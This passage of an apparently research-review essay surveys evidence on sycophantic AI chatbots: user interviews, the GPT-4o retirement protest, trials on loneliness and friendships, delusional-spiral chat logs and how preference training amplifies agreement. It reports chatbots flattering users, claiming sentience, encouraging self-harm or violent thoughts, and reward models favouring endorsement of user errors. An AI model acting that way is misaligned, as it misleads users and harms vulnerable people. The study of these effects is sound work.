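As in the experiments, such remarks could reflect either self-verification or a liking for praise. One participant had grown more confident since opening up to an AI, but couldn't tell whether this came from working through their problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give".

The interviews also show how a shared past can matter to users, which short experiments can't test because a chatbot has no shared past to refer to after three exchanges. One participant's companion had a stored memory of interacting with someone the participant had since lost. It sometimes brought this up, and the participant took comfort in not being the only one to carry the memory. Someone may stay with a companion because it remembers them, even if it flatters them no more than a rival would.

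Some people's use also faded. One participant talked to a therapeutic chatbot every day for six months to go over social encounters, then deleted it after realising they could do this alone. Another planned to stop using Claude once a stressful period had passed. For these people, heavy use reflected a temporary need rather than a lasting preference. But Eom and Renner found all their participants on Reddit forums about AI companions and chatbots, so their sample probably includes few people who tried a companion and didn't like it.

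Affirmation can matter most when someone is trying out an identity. Ma and colleagues describe a user who was already questioning their gender and asked characters to use "he" and "him". This felt so good that the user realised they were trans. The characters' agreement wasn't sycophancy, because there was no mistake for them to correct.

Views are more divided on Reddit's general ChatGPT forum. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched the forum for 73 terms related to sycophancy and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimate that 9.96% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour, 9.46% was negative, and 7.97% concerned instructions for reducing it. They got these figures by matching lists of words, which is a crude way to judge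 tone on a forum full of sarcasm, so the near tie shows only that both opinions were common.

The users who objected had found ways to catch a chatbot flattering them. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and it approved every one. Others asked the same question with opposite slants, or asked another chatbot. After catching the flattery, they told the chatbot to challenge faulty reasoning, learned to skip the compliments or switched to another system. One person stopped discussing personal matters with AI altogether. These people clearly don't want as much agreement as a default model gives them, though many wanted accurate answers about work or health rather than companionship.

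According to Noshin and colleagues, the people who valued affirmation were often dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had nobody supportive around them. This seems to conflict with self-verification theory, which predicts that people who think poorly of themselves will be wary of praise. But one user, who claimed to work in mental health, defended GPT-4o by arguing that it did more than tell people they were wonderful. For example, it told them that asking for help had taken courage. Ashokkumar and Swann would expect people with low self-esteem to accept praise for a particular act more easily than general praise, so the conflict may be smaller than it seems. Others with low self-esteem may have found the praise absurd and left without posting about it.

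If people seek affirmation from AI because they can't get it elsewhere, groups that often face rejection should use AI more. In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about 15 situations involving relationships, mental health, and gender or sexual health. Some responses fit this explanation well. One lesbian participant in a rural, religious area said she would rather discuss her gender with a chatbot than with people who might be prejudiced. Another said that looking for affirming material about being a trans man can be "long, disheartening, and even transphobic".

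On average, however, LGBTQ+ participants were 8.5 percentage points less likely than other participants to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The gap was 10 points for relationship advice. The comparison group had only 13 people, and the overall difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that LGBTQ+ people use chatbots more. Many preferred friends or family, and some worried about privacy. Others objected to sycophancy, including one who said a chatbot "only tells you what you want to hear".

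Some people both valued and resented chatbots' agreement. One participant called chatbots "pandering" and another compared them to a "yes man", but Hobbs and colleagues also list both among those who appreciated having an affirming place to vent. They may want different things at different times, and a single question about whether they like agreement would not reveal that.

The study also shows why developers should be careful about training a model to affirm users less across the board. The model might get better at not calling a man's sister a bigot after hearing only his side of an argument, but it could easily get worse at responding warmly when he says he is gay, which he is in a position to know.

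### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o was well liked and had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). It was already known for flattery, and that April OpenAI had reversed an update after users complained that the flattery had become excessive. Users protested the removal under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI announced a second retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

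The protest over GPT-4o's removal is the nearest thing to a natural test of what people miss when an agreeable companion disappears. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half the posts fitted none of the study's categories.

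Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts, and a post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
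| Its style of conversation and the quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a shared history | 11.4% |

The table has no separate row for agreement. Someone who missed being told they were right would probably have written about trust or style, which Wu defines by qualities such as naturalness, empathy and a grasp of context. We therefore have to work out from the details of the complaints whether people missed agreement, warmth or a familiar character.

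Many of them clearly missed a character. One user whom Lai quotes wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and another compared using the new model to "meeting a new person". *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten users' rapport with the chatbot and couldn't follow the private language they had developed with it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 16.73% of the discussions it analysed on a Reddit forum for people with AI partners were about changes of model. One member said that some people had successfully moved their companion to GPT-5. If that was right, some of what people loved was a personality and a history that another model could take over.

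Warmth comes up nearly as often. OpenAI (2026) said it restored GPT-4o partly because some subscribers preferred its "conversational style and warmth", and partly because they needed more time to move creative work to the new model. One of the protesters in Lai's study accused GPT-5 of "ignoring user emotions". Another said they didn't care whether it was smarter, because plenty of smart people are unpleasant.

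There is less direct evidence that people missed agreement. In fact, a user with health anxiety in the study by Noshin and colleagues complained that GPT-5 agreed with everything. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which examines Reddit posts about new models, describes a writer who had valued GPT-4o as a sharp critic of fiction and wanted a better critic than GPT-5. GPT-4o had picked up irony and symbolism without prompting, whereas GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it evidently hadn't.

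However, people who enjoy agreement rarely call it that. Cheng and colleagues' participants often mistook it for fairness, and a protester who wrote that GPT-4o understood them may have meant partly that it took their side. The most likely explanation is that most of the attached users missed a familiar character with a warm manner, and that months of easy agreement had helped make it feel safe. GPT-4o's withdrawal can't confirm this, because OpenAI changed the model's manner, abilities and familiarity at the same time.

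OpenAI's withdrawal of the model also took away a choice, and people sometimes fight to keep something because someone is taking it away. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user wrote. Among the 31 posts in Lai's study that used strong language such as "forced" or "imposed", about half made demands about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Some of the anger might have arisen even if the model OpenAI withdrew without warning had been blunt.

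The protesters were a small and very active group. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which wrote about ten each, and Lai's came from 381. Anyone who was content with GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the difference, had no reason to use the hashtag. The posts are therefore good evidence of how strongly some people felt, but we can't use them to estimate how many felt that way.

By contrast, when OpenAI announced the final retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That is a small share, but still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The figure also understates how many would have chosen GPT-4o in a fair comparison, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of them may never have had the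 option.

Users who paid didn't always get GPT-4o when they selected it. Wu reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever the user had picked. People who wanted GPT-4o for those conversations had less reason to keep selecting it. Meanwhile, OpenAI had adjusted the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the complaints and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users may have left GPT-4o because its successors had become more like it.

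Most importantly, people could use a newer model without choosing it, because ChatGPT opened with it by default. Anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to find it in a menu. A subscriber who had been happy with GPT-4o but never opened the menu would have counted among the 99.9%, even though she had never compared the two models.

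## What agreement does to users over weeks of use

The people who protested over GPT-4o wanted it back, but people can want a companion that does them no good. To find out whether agreement benefits the people who seek it, researchers have to follow users for weeks and compare them with similar people who used something else. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a system heavily may have been different from the start.

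### What people want from friends, and what sycophantic AI supplied

Ibrahim and colleagues ran four studies on how sycophantic AI affects people's close relationships before they let people choose between three chatbots. In the first, 228 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice about. Some rated how important four kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and the others rated the same for a conversation with an AI. In the second, 391 people discussed their situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and rated how much of each kind of support they had received. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

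| Kind of support | How much more people wanted it from a close person than from AI | How much more they got from sycophantic AI than from neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice and new perspectives) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

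The sycophantic AI gave users more emotional support than the neutral chatbot did, but no more information. People mainly want emotional support from friends, while they want information equally from friends and AI. Editing removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which may explain some of the gap in emotional support.

In the third study, 592 participants named a person they would normally consult, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood than the others did (0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26). The woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling might close the app and decide not to ring Ruth after all. That could be a loss, or it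 could mean that she feels better and Ruth gets more rest. The participants only made predictions, so the study doesn't show whether their real conversations went any worse.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most important because it followed people over time. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot talked to it twelve times over three weeks, and no memory carried over between conversations.

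| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller out of 7 | 0.19 |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did | 0.13 points, against 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with others | No detectable difference | 0.03 |
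| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | 0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (accepting that one may be wrong) | No detectable difference | 0.01 |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No detectable difference | 0.06 |

Users enjoyed the sycophantic chatbot throughout. Compared with users of the other two chatbots, they felt better after talking to it, found it more helpful and were more willing to act on its advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it over the weeks. But their emotional well-being was no better than that of the other users, and they were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people.

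The loss of satisfaction is small, at 0.19 points. We would see the same gap if one person in five gave a rating one point lower and everyone else's rating stayed the same. If we picked one person at random from each group, the neutral chatbot's user would be more satisfied about 56 times in 100. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects can add up across hundreds of millions of users, which is true if the effect lasts and occurs in ordinary use.

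The effect may well be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers wrote the 16 available topics around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical validation could do harm. That is a sensible way to look for an effect, but agreement should do less harm when someone wants help planning a birthday. On the other hand, the effect may be larger for someone who opens a companion app every night, because they will have many more than twelve conversations.

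There are also statistical reasons for caution. The researchers planned to measure social satisfaction, but only as an exploratory outcome. Three of the four primary outcomes (humility, self-enhancement and feeling understood by other people) showed no detectable effect. The fourth, the preference for AI or people as advisers, did shift, but the shift appeared early and didn't grow over the three weeks. Because the figures of 5.51 and 5.70 compare two chatbots, they can't show by themselves whether the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

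Ibrahim and colleagues tested one explanation for why agreement from a chatbot makes friends less satisfying. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The narrower gap between feeling understood by AI and by people accounted for 41% of the loss in satisfaction, while feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. They conclude that users come to judge their friends against the chatbot. This is plausible, but the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, not the gap, so the gap may not have caused the loss. They also calculated the gap partly from how well people felt their friends and family understood them, and people who are dissatisfied with their friends tend to say their friends don't understand them. The gap may therefore partly measure the dissatisfaction it is meant to explain.

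Another possible explanation is that people came away blaming the person they had complained about. In an extra study of 1,099 people, the researchers found no sign of this when they compared one conversation with a sycophantic AI to one with a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues did find that endorsement made people less willing to repair a quarrel, but they compared it with disapproval rather than with a neutral response.

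### Liking less and wanting more

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship, by joking, professing feelings, confiding in the user and showing an interest in them. A chatbot can do all this and still disagree, so the trial is evidence about the warmth of companions more than about their sycophancy.

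The researchers controlled the behaviour with a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to it. Adding the pattern makes the model friendlier, and subtracting it makes the model colder. By varying the amount, they set five levels of friendliness, and they randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one. Participants talked to their chatbot about either personal matters or British politics for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

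In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the cold ones. Yet over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and by the end they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists who study addiction call these two responses liking and wanting. They usually rise and fall together, but a habitual gambler may still want to bet while enjoying it less.

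The friendlier chatbots had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations and not statistically significant. These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects over a month. People who discussed personal matters finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

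Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking how sad people felt when conversations ended, and most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose the chatbot. Participants couldn't show wanting by coming back more often because the study set their schedule.

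In the trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 23.0% of participants wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they describe as a signal of dependency. That figure is easy to misread, because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting each rose or fell, and random movement would have put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and personal conversations, the closest match to real companionship, it was one more for every 11.

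The two trials' results differ on one point. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants felt more understood by their chatbot as the weeks went by, while Kirk and colleagues' felt less understood, particularly with the friendlier versions. The teams used different models, questions and schedules, any of which could explain the difference. Perhaps agreement keeps its appeal longer than displays of affection do, but nobody has compared the two over the same month.

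### Comfort and loneliness

People often feel better after talking to an AI companion, which has some value even if the feeling doesn't last. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case for benefit, reporting that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. It also reports that users described this relief in app reviews, although people who got nothing from an app may not have stayed to review it.

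The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later trial with less encouraging results. Researchers there randomly assigned 296 first-year students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some talked to Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Others texted a fellow student they didn't know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Sam eased negative moods better than the journal did, but only the students who texted a stranger became less lonely.

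Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the strangers' did, but the students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, a one-sided relationship with an AI companion might feel satisfying and still leave its user lonely.

Other trials found small effects or none. In one, described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for 21 days, and the two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or in their relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports tiny improvements in belonging and loneliness among students who used Flourish, an app built to improve well-being.

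These averages may hide larger benefits for people with little company. First-year students meet new people constantly, and Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC study, thinks companions could be more valuable to isolated older adults. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a user with nobody to talk to describes Character.AI as "the only social interaction I get on a daily basis", so the companion may not be taking the place of a friend. None of these trials settles whether companions help isolated people, because none recruited mainly isolated people. Ibrahim and colleagues did check whether sycophancy affected people with weaker social ties differently, and found no sign that it did.

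Personal advice from AI has had similar results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. But their well-being was no better than the hobby group's, and right after the conversation it had been slightly worse, as might be expected after talking about their problems. Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so it can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped.

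### What happens when people stop

In the newest large trial, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the assistants with a browser extension. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Their mood and general well-being didn't detectably change. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still less lonely.

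Agreement probably had little to do with this. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants who stopped using it said they had asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead. An AI that constantly contradicted its users would displace such conversations just as much if it were equally convenient. Removing all sycophancy from a model could therefore still leave its users somewhat lonelier.

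The result has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who expected to feel better without AI may have reported that they did. The one-day group also had a higher dropout rate than the two-week group (26% versus 14%), perhaps because its members stood to earn much less.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. People felt closer to the chatbot after each session, whether or not it used information about them. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The conversations may have caused these changes, but the study can't confirm this because it randomly varied only the use of personal information and had no group that avoided AI.

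### Heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied emotional use of ChatGPT in two ways (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They first ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small group of heavy users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. An average across all users may therefore be a poor guide to the people for whom a companion matters most.

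The companion trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), followed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People with personal topics were slightly lonelier at the end than those who chose their own (0.03 points on a four-point scale) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used a voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed. These comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which itself depended on people's assigned group.

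The trial is better known for finding that people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended on the chatbot more. Although the trial was randomised, this finding is correlational because participants decided for themselves whether to talk for 5 minutes or 25, and lonely participants had more reason to keep talking.

Longer studies have the same problem. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Both could be true, since lonely people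 may turn to AI and then become a little lonelier. But the finding that chatbot use predicts loneliness is not firm, because it appeared with only one of the two measures.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being. The researchers suggest that AI companions displace human company, but they measured all three in the same survey, so people may equally have turned to chatbots after their social lives had shrunk. The study also lost nearly two thirds of its participants between surveys.

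In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts to try to get better evidence of whether companions cause changes in their users. They found 3,451 people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they joined a Replika forum. They matched these users with similar people who had posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about films and cute animals, and compared how each group's language changed. Replika users came to write more about emotions, grief and other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

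This design removes differences that stay constant, such as a gloomy way of writing, but not the effect of a new misfortune that leads someone to Replika. A man whose wife has just died may install the app, join the forum and write about grief and loneliness for a year, and he might have written even more bleakly without the app. The 15 users the team interviewed valued the validation and the chance to rehearse difficult conversations, but some worried about relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from people.

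### Delusional spirals

For a few people, the harm has been far worse than losing a fifth of a point of satisfaction. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chat logs, many of them through a support group, from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages. One user tried to found a church. Another came to believe that the AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

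The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. They found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, and in 21% the chatbot claimed or hinted that it was sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

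Agreement could plausibly feed a delusion. If someone says they have discovered a secret code in physics, a friend will probably look worried, but a chatbot that calls the idea profound gives them a reason to continue. Moore and colleagues selected people who had already come to harm and included no ordinary users for comparison, so the logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Sycophancy also can't be the whole cause, because default models affirm most people a good deal and most people don't become deluded.

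### What a choice can show about welfare

Economists often treat choices as evidence of what makes people better off. On this view, if the woman picks a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral one, she has shown that it suits her better, and outsiders shouldn't claim otherwise. The argument is strongest when people can see the consequences of their choices. Someone who buys uncomfortable shoes finds out within a day and buys a different pair next time.

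The harm that Ibrahim and colleagues found is much harder to notice, because it appears in people's friendships rather than in the app and is too small for anyone to detect in her own life. If the woman enjoys her dinners with Ruth slightly less this month, she will probably blame Ruth or the restaurant. Even a year of experience might not correct her choice, because she can't see how that year would have gone with the neutral chatbot. To form a reflective preference, she would need the results of trials as well as time.

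First impressions also exaggerate how much people will prefer friendlier chatbots later. Kirk and colleagues' participants still preferred the friendlier chatbots in the last session, but their lead in the ratings had been nearly three times as large in the first.

These results don't prove that people who choose agreement are making a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues had one group choose between three chatbots and followed a different group for three weeks, so the people who like agreement most may be the ones it harms least. Researchers could check by asking people which chatbot they would choose before assigning them one at random.

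People's choices sometimes match how much an activity helps them, too. When the UBC trial ended, the students who had texted a stranger were the most likely to carry on, followed by those who had talked to Sam and then those who had kept a journal. The three activities ranked in the same order by how much they had helped.

Finally, a pleasant conversation is worth something in itself, just as a good film is worth watching even if it doesn't raise well-being scores three weeks later. If the woman knew that an hour of sympathy each night might make her friendships very slightly less satisfying, she could reasonably decide to continue. At present she makes that choice without knowing about the possible effect on her friendships.

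## How a taste for agreement becomes a training signal

When the woman whose friend Maya keeps cancelling gives a thumbs-up to the advice "Block her," she may also influence the advice that a later model gives strangers. Training can greatly amplify a slight preference for agreement.

### From a choice to a reward

Preference-based training usually starts with people choosing between two replies to the same message. Suppose two replies to the woman are equally warm, clear and detailed, but one supports her plan to block Maya and the other suggests asking Maya why she cancelled. The developer can learn little from a single choice between them, because people differ and change their minds, so it takes thousands of choices to see which kind of reply people tend to prefer.

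The developer uses these choices to fit the reward model, often with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the difference between two replies' scores, or rewards, into the chance that people will pick the first reply:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The letter e stands for a constant, about 2.718. If the rewards are equal, each reply has a 50% chance, and A's chance approaches 100% as its lead grows. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible. Rearranging the formula gives the lead that a record of wins implies:

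reward of A − reward of B = ln(A's share of wins / B's share of wins)

If agreeing replies win 55% of otherwise equal pairs, they lead by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

### From a reward to a model

Next, the developer adjusts the original model so that its replies earn higher rewards. With no limit on this, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

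average reward − penalty strength × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when the new model gives every reply the same probability as the old one did, and it grows as the two models' probabilities become more different.

This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how training changes a model's behaviour. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training.) The ideal model multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(reward / penalty strength), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a choice between agreeing and challenging, that means:

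new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(reward gap / penalty strength)

Dividing the gap of 0.20 by a penalty strength of 0.1 gives an exponent of 2.0, which multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4. A model that agreed half the time therefore goes from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 7.4 to 1. It now agrees about 88% of the time, an increase of 38 percentage points, although raters leaned towards agreement by only five.

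The next table repeats the calculation for other cases. Each entry gives how often a model agrees after training if it agreed half the time before.

| Pairs won by agreeing replies | Penalty strength 1 | Penalty strength 0.5 | Penalty strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the model agrees exactly as often as raters preferred agreement. A weaker penalty exaggerates the preference, because training pushes the model towards whichever reply is more likely to win. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a 55% win rate for agreement, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree only 7% of the time afterwards.

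Real training doesn't meet the assumptions behind these figures. The calculation treats agreement as all or nothing and gives every agreeing reply the same reward. It also assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them perfectly and a training method that reaches the ideal result. Shapira and colleagues point out that the outcome of strong training depends heavily on the highest-scoring replies, so a few unusually appealing agreeing replies could matter more than the average one.

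The example also leaves out everything else raters care about. Suppose that accurate replies win 60% of otherwise equal pairs, a reward lead of 0.41, and that the rewards for accuracy and agreement add up. When a user says something false, a reply that agrees gains 0.20 for agreement but loses 0.41 for inaccuracy. The same calculation then takes agreement from 50% to 11%. Raters who lean towards agreement can therefore still train a model to correct a user who names the wrong capital of Australia.

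But a rater can't look up whether the woman should block Maya, so on questions like hers, raters' preference for accuracy probably does much less to offset their preference for agreement. This would help explain why Anthropic found more sycophancy in Claude's conversations about relationships than in its advice overall, although those conversations also differ in other ways.

### Whose preference, and when

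The 55% figure could describe 100 raters who each lean slightly towards agreement, or 55 who always choose agreement and 45 who always choose to be challenged. A reward model whose only inputs are messages and replies gets the same data in both cases, so it learns the same gap between the two kinds of reply and trains the same model. In the second case, that model agrees with all 100 raters 88% of the time. This gives the 55 nearly everything they wanted, rather than a compromise between the two groups.

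A sizeable minority of people probably prefer a chatbot that argues with them. When people chose between three chatbots, at least a fifth picked the one that had argued with them. A developer who trained one model on those choices without knowing who had made them would have little reason to serve that group.

Quick ratings could also favour agreement. Someone who taps thumbs-up or thumbs-down between messages may, like the hurried participants in Swann's experiments, respond to the initial appeal of praise rather than give the judgement they would reach after thinking about it. This is an inference from small psychology experiments in which people judged other people.

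The inference applies less clearly to paid raters, who often judge replies to somebody else and may not enjoy seeing a stranger praised. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the same person writes the message and judges the reply, because people tend to favour replies that match their beliefs. If the woman is wrong about Maya, she will probably make the same mistake when she rates the advice.

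### How far people's judgements reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) provides the best-known early evidence. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from one of Anthropic's public collections of human preferences on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how much each feature affected people's choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also tended to choose truthful replies.

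An effect of six points would make the invented figure of 55% realistic. Even a small effect could lead to a large change in the model, because the size of the change depends on how hard the developer trains.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three collections of human choices. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

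| Collection | Who judged the replies | Preferred reply agreed more | Equally | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | People using a public site for comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections. When one reply was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. Those shares are close to the 55% in the worked example, although the replies also differed in other ways.

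Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. They conclude that human feedback contains no general taste for flattery, and the data largely support this. But they add that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right could learn to agree with users in general. If most users in the training data make sensible claims, a model that agrees with everyone will usually earn a good reward.

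The collections differed most on mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the kind of claim people bring to companions. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred replies were more likely to be the more agreeable ones, by 23 points. The gap was 3 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment people slightly preferred the less agreeable replies. These results may rest on only a little over 100 comparisons each, but they suggest that a developer can draw quite different lessons about the same sort of message depending on the raters and instructions.

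Users' claims about themselves are especially relevant to self-verification. In Community Alignment, people tended to reject replies that endorsed unsupported claims of this kind, by about 8 points. The other collections contained too few cases to measure this. The result combines boasts and self-criticism, so it can't show whether people would reward a reply that agreed with "people get tired of me".

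### Data, optimisation and artificial judges

Shapira and colleagues argue that people's choices create the bias and that optimisation, the stage that pushes the model towards higher rewards, amplifies it. To test this, they added a user's mistaken belief to questions with known answers. They had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average.

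Researchers had a model write several replies to each question and kept only the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on questions where agreeing with the user had scored higher than correcting them, and less sycophantic on the rest. Optimisation can therefore reduce sycophancy when the reward favours correction.

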